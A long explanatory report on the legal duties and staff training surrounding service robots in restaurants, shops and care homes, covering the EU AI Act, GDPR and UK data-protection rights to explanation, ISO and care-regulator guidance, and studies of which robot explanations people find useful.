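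The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect listed provisions of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers will therefore have to design such robots so that people can oversee them, but the change does not oblige a restaurant to put trained people in charge of one. The restaurant still has its ordinary duties as an employer and should follow the manufacturer's instructions.

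Article 4 is not among the articles that apply to Section B products either. Read literally, this means the literacy duty will cover the robot's customer chat software but not the high-risk software that stops it from hitting customers. The lawmakers may not have intended this. Until the classification rules for products take effect in August 2028, it seems safer for managers to assume that Article 4 covers the whole robot.

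The patrol robot's fall alert is harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, detecting situations that may lead to physical harm is a safety function, and a missed detection is a possible failure. But a safety component has to serve a safety function for the product it belongs to, or endanger people when it fails. The robot doesn't create the danger of a resident's fall, although a missed alert could leave the resident without help. If the robot is ordinary machinery, Article 26 would not apply whether or not the alert is a safety component. If the provider sells the robot as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it stays in Section A, and Articles 14 and 26 can apply from 2 August 2028.

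| Output | Likely status | What the AI Act asks of the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot's fall alert | Probably not high-risk, unless the robot is a medical device | Support AI literacy; for a high-risk medical device, trained oversight from 2 August 2028 |
| Delivery robot's stop | Possibly high-risk machinery | Support AI literacy, at least until August 2028 |
| Entrance robot's match | High-risk biometrics | Support AI literacy; trained oversight and two-person checks from 2 December 2027 |

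If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date, the stricter rules for high-risk systems apply to that model only after a significant change in its design. This includes units sold later. A shop could therefore install an entrance robot in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, as long as the model was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed. Even so, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline may apply to a care home run by a council.

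The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. The delay makes sense for providers, who would otherwise have to build to standards that don't exist, but less sense for Article 26's requirement that overseers have training and authority, since a care home can train its night staff without a technical standard.

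### Was it right to soften the literacy duty?

The lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened small ones. This argument has some merit, because training costs and staff turnover already hold back many English care services, and a manager can't guarantee what each worker will remember on a night shift. *EU AI Act* (2026), by AI Campus, a German online learning platform, welcomes lawmakers' decision to keep the duty at all and calls the new version "pragmatically recalibrated".

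The old duty was not very burdensome. It required only best efforts, and the European Commission had already said that employers did not have to measure what their employees knew about AI. A restaurant could probably have met the duty with a short session for its waiters. The amendment therefore saves employers little, unless they had misread the old text as requiring tests and certificates.

The word "sufficient" is gone. It was vague, but it allowed a regulator or a worker to argue that an employer had provided too little training. A company could now describe even a course like Rite Aid's, which barely mentioned false matches, as a measure to support AI literacy. A worker could still object that the course ignored the people on whom staff use the system, but that argument is harder to win than one that the training was insufficient.

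The softer wording matters most where Article 26 doesn't apply. That article will still require a deployer of a high-risk biometric system to find people with the necessary competence, but a care home whose patrol robot misses four falls in five may have no duty under the AI Act beyond Article 4. The change seems harmless for a robot that carries soup, but I would rather lawmakers had kept the old standard for robots that staff rely on to find fallen residents.

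A manager can do more than the law requires. Before a care worker's first night with the robot, the manager can check whether the training worked by asking the worker what it means when the phone gives no alerts and what to do about a possible fall.

### ISO 31101 and ISO 13482

In November 2023, ISO published ISO 31101, a standard for organisations that provide services with robots (ISO, 2023). Its examples include delivering food in restaurants, carrying goods to hospital patients and giving directions in shopping malls. It sets requirements for a safety management system, meaning the organisation's arrangements for planning, running, checking and improving the service. An organisation can adopt the standard voluntarily, or a customer can demand it in a contract.

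The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 sets safety requirements that manufacturers use when designing personal care robots. A robot can meet these requirements and still work in a home where nobody knows how to stop it. Good procedures do not make a badly designed robot safe, and ISO 31101 states that it is not a product safety standard.

ISO has been revising ISO 13482, so a manager who receives a certificate should check which edition it names and whether that edition is still current. A new edition would not automatically change ISO 31101, which cites the 2014 edition by date. Under ISO's rules for dated references, only the cited edition applies.

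ISO 31101 costs 181 Swiss francs. A free preview of the final draft from August 2023 contains the full introduction, scope and references, but only the headings of the clauses that set the requirements. In the introduction, ISO expects the provider to explain how to use the robot, and the deployer to understand that explanation and report back what it learns about safety in actual use. For example, a care home that finds that a low bed keeps the robot from detecting falls should tell the provider as well as its own staff.

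The headings show which subjects the paid text covers:

| Subject | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Roles | 5.3, roles, responsibilities and authorities |
| Competence | 7.2, competence; 7.3, awareness |
| Communication | 7.4, within the organisation and with interested parties; 8.2, with users |
| Operating procedures | 8.1, operational planning and control; 8.3, consideration for third parties |
| Incidents | 8.4, emergency preparedness and response; 8.5, managing hazardous events; 10.2, corrective action |

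ISO's management standards share much of their wording. Under the usual competence clause, an organisation identifies the skills its people need, makes sure they have them, and checks whether any training worked. If clause 7.2 follows that pattern, as its heading suggests, a deployer that adopts ISO 31101 takes on a firmer duty than Article 4 now imposes. Clause 8.3 may also be useful to the restaurant, since a wheelchair user stuck behind a robot might be a bystander rather than the person it is serving.

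A small restaurant probably doesn't need a full management system with internal audits for one delivery robot. Its manager could still use the headings as a free checklist, starting with who is in charge of the robot on each shift.

### What the care regulator expects in England

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and adult social care in England but does not approve particular technologies. Its statement *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, dated 21 May 2026, applies existing care regulations to AI instead of creating separate rules. The CQC says it may later develop guidance on AI for different sectors. The statement mentions wearable devices and home sensors, not robots, but a patrol robot that uses AI to detect falls would raise the same issues.

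The CQC names five regulations as examples. Regulation 9, on person-centred care, includes giving people the right information to make choices, and Regulation 10 protects their privacy and dignity. Regulation 11, on consent, applies directly to training because staff who ask for consent must understand the care they are proposing. A care worker who asks a resident to agree to a robot's night patrols therefore needs to know whether it films the room. Regulation 12 requires safe care and equipment. Regulation 17, on governance, covers risk management and monitoring the AI's output.

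The CQC also sets out principles that care organisations must follow. AI may support human decisions but not replace them. Organisations must continuously monitor and evaluate the AI's outputs, and have ways to recognise, report and investigate problems so that they can learn from them. People who use the AI must be "sufficiently trained and confident in using the technology".

The CQC's wording on training is therefore more demanding for an English care home, which the AI Act does not cover, than Article 4 is for a home in the EU. However, the CQC does not define "sufficiently" and describes its principles as a high-level illustration. Confidence is also a questionable goal by itself. Staff need enough confidence to override the robot, but a care worker who is very confident in the robot may stop doing her own rounds.

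The CQC acknowledges that human oversight can increase workload. A home that expects a robot to save staff time should therefore set aside some of that time for checking alerts and recording errors, or the required monitoring will take staff time away from care.

### What a local procedure adds

Three days before the CQC's statement, the London borough of Islington added a chapter on AI to its adult social care procedures. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) gives sensors and cameras that detect falls as an example of AI that practitioners might encounter. It says that AI should support their professional judgement rather than replace it, and that there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care.

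The rest of what managers must teach is mostly existing professional standards. Social Work England, the regulator of social workers, expects them to be accountable for their practice, keep clear records of how they reached decisions and improve their digital skills. The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates several other professions, has standards on confidentiality, communication, records and adapting to new technology. Staff should also follow any local AI policy and ask their line manager if in doubt.

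This approach has advantages because professional standards don't go out of date whenever a provider updates its software, and a social worker who has to record the reasons for a decision can't simply write that the computer recommended it. The CQC instead emphasises the organisation's duty to train staff, monitor outputs and investigate errors. The two documents can be used together, but neither covers what a particular alert means or how often it is wrong.

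Islington's procedure would not be enough for a care home with a patrol robot. Care assistants in England do not have to register with either professional regulator, so the standards do not bind many of the people who would answer the robot's alerts. The advice to ask a line manager also helps only if the manager is available and knows more about the robot. A care worker responding to a possible fall at night cannot wait for an answer the way a social worker writing an assessment usually can. The home would need to brief care workers beforehand and give them the number of someone on call who knows the robot.

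## When does a person have a legal right to an explanation?

The law rarely obliges staff to explain a robot's output to the person it affects. In the EU and the UK, the clearest right to an explanation comes from data protection law, and it applies when software makes an important decision about someone without a person properly considering it. Few robot actions meet that description. A delivery robot that stops in front of a chair isn't making a decision about a person, and a care worker who answers a fall alert judges for herself whether the resident needs help.

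### The threshold in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contracts, for example when an authority refuses a benefit. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a similarly significant effect is harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Both affect a person far more than a robot's reminder to drink.

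A decision can be solely automated even when an employee takes part in it. In 2017 a group of EU data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". An employee who approves every score on the screen adds nothing to the decision, so Article 22 still applies.

The software's output can itself be the decision. Rijo reports that in the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's score could be an automated decision if a bank or landlord "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a robot's face match might be the decision to remove a customer from a shop, even if a shop assistant tells the customer to leave.

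Data protection authorities read Article 22 as banning such decisions, not just requiring an explanation, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for "special category" data, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify someone, because the organisation then needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

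The Dutch data protection authority applied this ban to Uber and fined the company €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated them if low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out, so even a temporary measure can be significant. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

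Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reported that the company called the fine "disproportionate" and said that people now take part in these decisions. A customer who has to leave one shop usually loses much less than a driver who can't work, so the case doesn't settle whether a service robot's decisions are significant.

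### What counts as an explanation

Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions about them, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. The organisation must provide this information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. This wording could support a wider duty, but people affected by other automated decisions can't rely on it.

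The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) is the leading case on what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

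An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had given CK nothing more. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what exactly the agency had to tell her. An expert had advised them that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each of her characteristics, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the agency's account.

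The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court reasoned that people can't contest a decision effectively, or even give their point of view on it, if they don't know why the organisation reached it.

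The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. CK could have received most of what the expert listed and still not have understood why she was refused a €10 contract. Complex software doesn't excuse an organisation either, so a care home that can't understand its provider's software must still explain a decision that falls under Article 22.

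For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An invented example of such a counterfactual explanation is "With two more years at the same address, you would have received the contract." This kind of explanation suits credit scoring, where the data are facts that a person can check and sometimes change. It is much less useful for a face match, because a customer gains little from hearing that the shop would have served her if her face had looked less like someone else's. To contest the match, she needs to know which photograph the software compared with her face and why that photograph was on the list.

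Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that an organisation making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court instead of refusing to answer. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the interests have to be weighed in each case.

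The deployer, rather than the provider, is usually the controller, which is data protection law's term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A shop that answers a customer with "the manufacturer won't tell us" has not met its duty to explain. Before signing a contract for a robot, the service manager should therefore make sure that the provider will supply enough information for an explanation. There may be little time to get it later. According to Rijo, an Austrian court that applied the judgment in May 2025 gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

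EU governments want to amend parts of the GDPR, but negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Articles 15 and 22 stay in force in the meantime.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

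The threshold is similar to the EU's. Under Article 22A, in the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. When a decision meets both conditions, Article 22C requires the organisation to:

- give the person information about the decision
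- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

Article 22B is stricter about special category data. An organisation may not take a significant decision by software alone if the decision uses any such data, unless one of two conditions applies. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. The second is that the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. The UK has therefore kept something close to the old ban for robots that watch residents' health or compare customers' faces.

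The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), says that organisations must explain each such decision to the person it concerns. The person needs to know how the organisation reached this decision and what it means for them, so repeating a privacy notice about how the system generally works is not enough. They also need to know how to challenge the decision, and the organisation should tell them this when it gives them the decision. If they challenge it, the organisation must act within a month, or three months if the case is complex.

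In this respect, UK law now requires more of organisations than EU law does. CK had to request an explanation under Article 15, whereas under the UK's first safeguard the organisation must offer one unprompted. The difference could matter a great deal to a customer facing a shop assistant, because someone who doesn't suspect that software made the decision is unlikely to request an explanation. People in the UK can still make a request under Article 15 too. UK courts don't have to follow the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment, but they may take it into account.

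The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) also defines a decision broadly, as an outcome reached after analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. But a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information, rather than just applying a rule that a human has already set. For example, if a business decides which payment cards it takes and a machine rejects the others, the human made the decision.

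Whether the effect is significant depends on the person and the context. The ICO says that effects on health, reputation and access to essential services may qualify, and that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for someone at risk. If an organisation can't reliably tell which people its decisions affect significantly, it should apply the safeguards to everyone they affect.

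Human involvement is meaningful only if it happens for every decision, before the organisation applies it and while someone can still change it. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody reviews the decisions in between. The work of the people who designed the software doesn't count either. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

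This guidance was not yet final in mid-November 2026. The ICO's *Technology*, its list of guidance in preparation, gave "Winter 2026" as the publication date, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still called the guidance forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect until 2027. The articles already bind organisations, so managers can't wait for either document. The ICO may still change the details of its test, and ministers can change by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

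### What the AI Act adds

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act concern what people must be told about an AI system that affects them, and two of these require only a notice.

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a robot on wheels. If a robot recognises emotions or sorts people into categories by their biometric data, the deployer must tell the people exposed to it that it does this. A care home with a companion robot that checks residents' faces for signs of sadness would have to tell them about the checks, but Article 50 doesn't entitle a resident to an explanation of why the robot classified her as sad.

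Article 26(11) applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. If a system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system on them. Customers will probably find this notice more useful than the one under Article 50, because they can see that a robot is greeting them but not that it is comparing their face with photographs. Like the other duties on deployers of high-risk biometrics, this one starts in December 2027.

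Only Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Several conditions limit this right:

- The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system must be high-risk because its use is on the Annex III list, and critical infrastructure doesn't count.
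- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives the person this right.

The second condition excludes most service robots. Article 86 does not apply to a robot that is high-risk only because of the product it belongs to, however badly its failure might hurt someone. This excludes the delivery robot's collision avoidance. It also excludes a patrol robot sold as a medical device, so a high-risk system could supervise a resident for years without the resident having a right to an explanation under the AI Act.

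The entrance robot falls under Article 86 because it identifies people by their faces. The article might also cover a care worker whose employer disciplined her based on software's rating of how fast she answered the robot's alerts. In both cases, the right will presumably have no practical effect until December 2027, or possibly later for models already on the market by then.

Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR, whose Article 22 covers only decisions in which no person was meaningfully involved. Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. An EU shop that gives its staff a genuine choice may therefore fall outside Article 22 but still be subject to Article 86.

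### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, but the duties apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo, who cites the law firm White & Case. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it. Older summaries of the Colorado law may describe duties or dates that no longer hold, so a manager in that state should check the current text with a lawyer.

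### The three robots

| Robot output | Is it a decision about a person? | Did software alone decide? | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot stops in the aisle | No, it detects an obstacle | Yes | None under data protection law or Article 86 |
| Patrol robot reports a fall | Perhaps | No, a care worker goes to look | Very unlikely |
| Patrol robot misses a fall | Arguable | Yes, if nobody else checks | Unsettled |
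| Entrance robot reports a match and the customer has to leave | Yes | Depends on the assistant | Possible under data protection law; Article 86 in the EU from December 2027 |

The delivery robot is the easiest case. It detects that something is close ahead and applies a rule its designers set, without evaluating any information about the wheelchair user. The effect on her may be serious, particularly if she can't reach the toilet or the exit, but data protection law doesn't cover every machine that obstructs someone. It could apply if the robot analysed customers' faces or past orders to choose whom to serve first.

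When the patrol robot reports a possible fall, a care worker goes to the room and decides what to do. The alert may disturb the resident's sleep, but that is far less serious than losing access to credit. Staff should answer a resident who asks why someone came in at three in the morning because doing so is courteous and part of good care, not because Article 22 requires it.

A missed fall is harder to classify. Suppose a resident has fallen behind the bed, but the software analyses the image of the room, finds no fall and sends no alert, so no care worker considers whether the resident needs help. This outcome comes from analysis, influences what staff do and may seriously affect the resident's health, so on the ICO's broad definition it could be a significant decision that software took alone. If it also involves health data, the home would need a basis in law or explicit consent, which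 many residents with dementia can't give.

The home could reply that it never decided to leave the resident without help, and that failing to notice a fall is different from considering someone's case and refusing. This is a good reply if care workers still do their rounds, because the robot then only adds to what they see. It is weaker if the home has cancelled the rounds, because the robot's alerts then determine who gets a visit. The ICO's examples concern matters such as credit, benefits and pay, so they don't settle the question. A court might prefer to treat a missed fall as a failure of care, as most families probably would.

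### Did the shop assistant really decide?

The entrance robot comes closest to the threshold. The software analyses a person's face, and the customer may end up on the pavement.

To enforce a manager's earlier ban, the robot's software has to estimate how alike two faces are. If it picks out the wrong customer, no manager ever decided to ban her. The shop could argue that the software decides nothing and only applies the manager's ban, like a machine that rejects payment cards, but the comparison is weak because the machine only checks whether a card is of an accepted type.

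Whether the effect is significant depends on the shop. Having to leave a gift shop is unpleasant, but having to leave the only pharmacy in town may mean going without medicine, as some of Rite Aid's customers found. A public accusation of theft can also damage someone's reputation. Being told to leave arguably has a legal effect too, because in English law a customer who stays after the shop withdraws permission is trespassing. A shop can't tell from a match who needs a prescription, so on the ICO's advice it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

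The remaining question is the shop assistant's part in the decision. The ICO's draft lists five things the human should do or have, and the table shows how they apply to two invented assistants in the same shop.

| What the ICO looks for | Assistant who obeys the handset | Assistant who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision in time to affect it | Reads "match" and walks over | Compares the pictures before approaching |
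| Can influence the outcome | Has orders to remove everyone the software matches | Can serve the customer instead |
| Has discretion and authority to change it | Needs the manager's approval to ignore a match | Can set the match aside alone |
| Has suitable training | Knows how to use the app | Knows how often matches are wrong, and why |
| Considers the relevant data | Sees an instruction | Sees both pictures and the reason for the ban |

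The two assistants may look identical to the customer, since each walks up and asks her to leave, but software made the first decision and a person made the second. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* notes the same point in the ICO's work on advertising, where some human involvement does not necessarily exempt a decision from the rules.

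Rite Aid's employees formally made the final decision, but the FTC said they had very little information or training to base it on. Their involvement would probably not have been meaningful under the ICO's test, even though an employee confronted every customer in person.

If the assistant merely obeyed the software, which uses biometric data to identify people, both the EU and the UK require the shop to have either explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. The shop can hardly claim that the people on its list of banned customers consented, and a customer listed by mistake certainly didn't. Unless the shop can point to such a law, the decision was unlawful, even if the assistant explained it well.

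If the assistant really decided, Articles 22 and 22C don't apply, and an English customer has no specific right to an explanation of the match. It seems odd that a careful shop owes the customer less than a careless one, but the difference is small in practice. The ICO says that organisations should record how the human took part in each decision, so a shop that claims its assistant decided should have the assistant's reasons in writing. If it has none, that is some evidence that the assistant didn't decide.

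In the EU, whether staff used their own judgement will matter less from December 2027. Besides the two-person check on each match, a customer significantly affected by the decision will be able to ask for an explanation under Article 86 either way.

### Other laws that may require an answer

People can request their own personal data whether or not software made a decision about them. A customer can ask the shop for the picture its camera took and the record of the match, and a resident can ask the care home for the patrol log of her room. These records may show what happened even if nobody has to explain why. If the data are wrong, the person can have them corrected. A relative normally needs the resident's authority or a legal power to act for her. The GDPR doesn't cover the data of people who have died, so a family may be unable to use this right after a fatal fall.

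Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have also had to provide a process for data protection complaints (ICO, 2026). A customer who believes that the robot misidentified her can use this process without first proving that the decision was solely automated.

The wheelchair user in the restaurant has a better claim under equality law. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires businesses that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and to think about their needs in advance. The restaurant might have to change the robot's route or make a waiter responsible for moving it. She can ask for either change without knowing how the robot works, and it would help her more than an explanation would.

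Equality law can also put pressure on an organisation to explain its decisions. If a court could find discrimination from the facts in the absence of any other explanation, the organisation loses unless it shows that it did not discriminate. Suppose an entrance robot repeatedly singles out Black customers who are not on the list. A shop that can't explain the matches would find a claim very hard to defend, even if its assistants made the final decisions.

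Care homes in England must give residents the information they need to make choices, and they also have a duty of candour. After certain serious safety incidents, they must tell the resident or their representative what happened, apologise, and say what further enquiries they will make. This duty may well apply if a resident breaks a hip and lies undiscovered because the robot missed the fall. The home would then have to give a truthful account of the facts it knows, including that staff were relying on the robot, even if no court would call the robot's failure to raise an alarm a decision.

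British consumer law requires a business to provide a paid service with reasonable care and skill. A diner whose meal arrived cold because a robot stood in the aisle for half an hour might therefore be able to claim back part of the price, but this duty doesn't give the diner a right to learn why the robot stopped.

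## Which explanations of a robot's action do people find useful?

People mostly want an explanation when a robot does something unexpected, and they find it useful to hear what circumstance led to the action. Hearing what the robot is doing or its overall goal helps them much less. The evidence comes mainly from online surveys about household robots and from laboratory tests, and none of these studies set out to recruit care-home residents.

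### Six ways to explain a surprising action

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people about a robot that helps with kitchen chores. "Belief-desire-intention" is a common design for software that pursues goals. The robot's beliefs are the facts it has stored about the world, such as an entry recording that the dishwasher door is closed. Its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it is carrying out.

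The participants were 33 volunteers from academic institutions, 70% of them aged 25 to 34. They saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read at least three of six scenarios, each describing a chore and something unexpected the robot did. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it leaves the cups there, goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

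For each scenario, participants rated how surprised they were, said whether they wanted an explanation, and then rated six explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). The ratings below are averages over the scenarios. The example sentences are invented to show what each kind of explanation contains.

| Content | Example | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key context | "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm opening it before I fetch the cups." | 4.383 | 0.874 |
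| Key context plus a redundant action | The same, plus "Then I'll go to the table." | 4.061 | 1.011 |
| Many current beliefs | "The cups are on the table, the dishwasher is closed, the sink is empty and my hands are free." | 3.878 | 1.085 |
| Many current intentions | "I'll open the dishwasher, go to the table, pick up the cups, load them and shut the door." | 3.339 | 1.199 |
| High-level goal | "I'm tidying the kitchen." | 1.591 | 0.887 |
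| The action | "I'm going to the dishwasher." | 1.530 | 0.882 |

Naming the action scored worst, presumably because participants already knew what the robot was doing. The long list of beliefs scored much better, probably because it included the fact that mattered. Adding one unnecessary action to the best explanation lowered its score by about a third of a point. Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether that small difference could be due to chance, but the gap between 1.5 and 4.4 is probably too wide to be.

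If the delivery robot said "I have stopped," that would correspond to the lowest-rated explanation. "There is a bag in the aisle" would tell the wheelchair user or a waiter what to move.

The low score for naming the goal may not apply in a care home. In the dishwasher scenario, the user had given the order and so knew the goal, but a resident who wakes to find a robot at the door may not know why it is there. The robot's appearance may also matter. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that the more human a robot looked, the less often participants expected it to cite the user's instructions. "The manager told me to check the corridor" might therefore seem more natural from a box-shaped robot on wheels than from a humanoid.

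A high rating also doesn't show that an explanation helped anyone. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes, citing earlier research, that robots' explanations may not improve people's understanding or decisions. Wang and colleagues' participants only had to say what seemed useful, without having to predict the robot's next move or notice that it was making a mistake.

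### Surprise and timing

The more surprised participants were, the more often they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", so this does not mean that people were three times as likely to want an explanation. Wang and colleagues fitted a model that, if surprise entered it as a rating from 1 to 5, amounts to:

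odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise

At a rating of 1, "not at all surprised", the odds are about 0.73, a probability of 42%. The probability is 71% at 2 and 89% at 3. The model is based on 120 answers from 33 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is also easier to say yes in a survey than to listen to a robot while serving tables.

Wang and colleagues turned the finding into a rule for when the robot should explain an action. For each action, the software keeps a list of the actions people expect next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and the software adds it to the list, so the robot does not explain the same sequence again. The software can keep a separate list for each person, which would suit a care home where an agency worker is new to the robot and the other staff are used to it. The team built the rule into a simulated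 household robot but has not tested it with users.

This rule would not help with the patrol robot's worst error, which is missing a fall. After missing one, the robot moves on to the next room as it does every night. Nothing it does is unexpected, so the rule triggers no explanation, even though the family would want the missed fall explained more than anything else that night.

A robot that guides someone has to explain its movements while they happen. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged guide robot that spoke phrases of up to eight words to a person holding its harness. A large language model wrote the phrases. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Each walked a hallway route in both directions with three versions of the explanations:

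| What the robot described | Interval | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned route, using more camera images | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Participants liked to hear about an obstacle and then what to do about it. Only the difference between 3.74 and 3.26 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That difference suggests that the robot can talk too often, but the version that talked most often also used more camera images, so how often it talked may not be the only cause.

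The sighted participants found the frequent comments excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Two people are too few to determine how often a guide robot should speak, but the difference is a reason to be careful with studies that test people other than the intended users, such as students instead of care-home residents.

Young and colleagues also found that satisfaction with the explanations was very closely correlated with trust in the robot (0.949, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some correlation was to be expected, because the same people filled in both questionnaires after each walk and the trust questionnaire included questions about how the robot communicated. The correlation doesn't show that better explanations caused the trust, or that the robot deserved it.

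### What people ask

Wang and colleagues chose the explanations that their participants rated. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) instead collected the questions people would ask a household robot. They recruited 100 people online and showed each of them four or five short videos of robots doing chores and two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, participants wrote four questions for the robot and rated how important it was that a robot could answer them. The researchers removed 144 entries, mostly commands phrased as questions, which left 1,893.

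They sorted these into 12 categories. The examples in the table are invented, to show what each category might mean for the patrol robot.

| Category | Share | Example for the patrol robot |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what it did | 21.4% | Which rooms did you check? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you check the bathrooms too? |
| How well it did | 10.7% | Did you get a clear view of room 12? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you stop outside room 12? |
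| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | Was the door open? |
| Time | 6.5% | When did you last pass room 12? |
| How it knew | 6.4% | How did you know it was a person and not a blanket? |
| Beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | Do you enjoy the night shift? |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | What happens if someone falls behind the bed? |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How did you decide which room to check first? |
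| Future actions | 4.3% | Where are you going next? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How does your camera work in the dark? |

People rated questions about potential problems the most important, with an estimated average of 4.01 out of 5, although such questions were fairly rare. Questions about how the robot knew something scored almost as high. "Why" questions, which most research on explaining robots tries to answer, averaged 3.58. Only questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings ranked lower, and they still averaged 3.53, so people thought that all the categories mattered to some extent.

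This is consistent with the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Most of Wachowiak and colleagues' videos and reports showed robots doing their chores successfully, so there was often little to ask "why" about. In a care home, a family deciding whether to accept the patrol robot may care most about what happens if someone falls where it can't see them. They can find that in the list of known errors on the staff's briefing page, but not in a log of past patrols. After a fall, the same family would presumably ask why no alert came.

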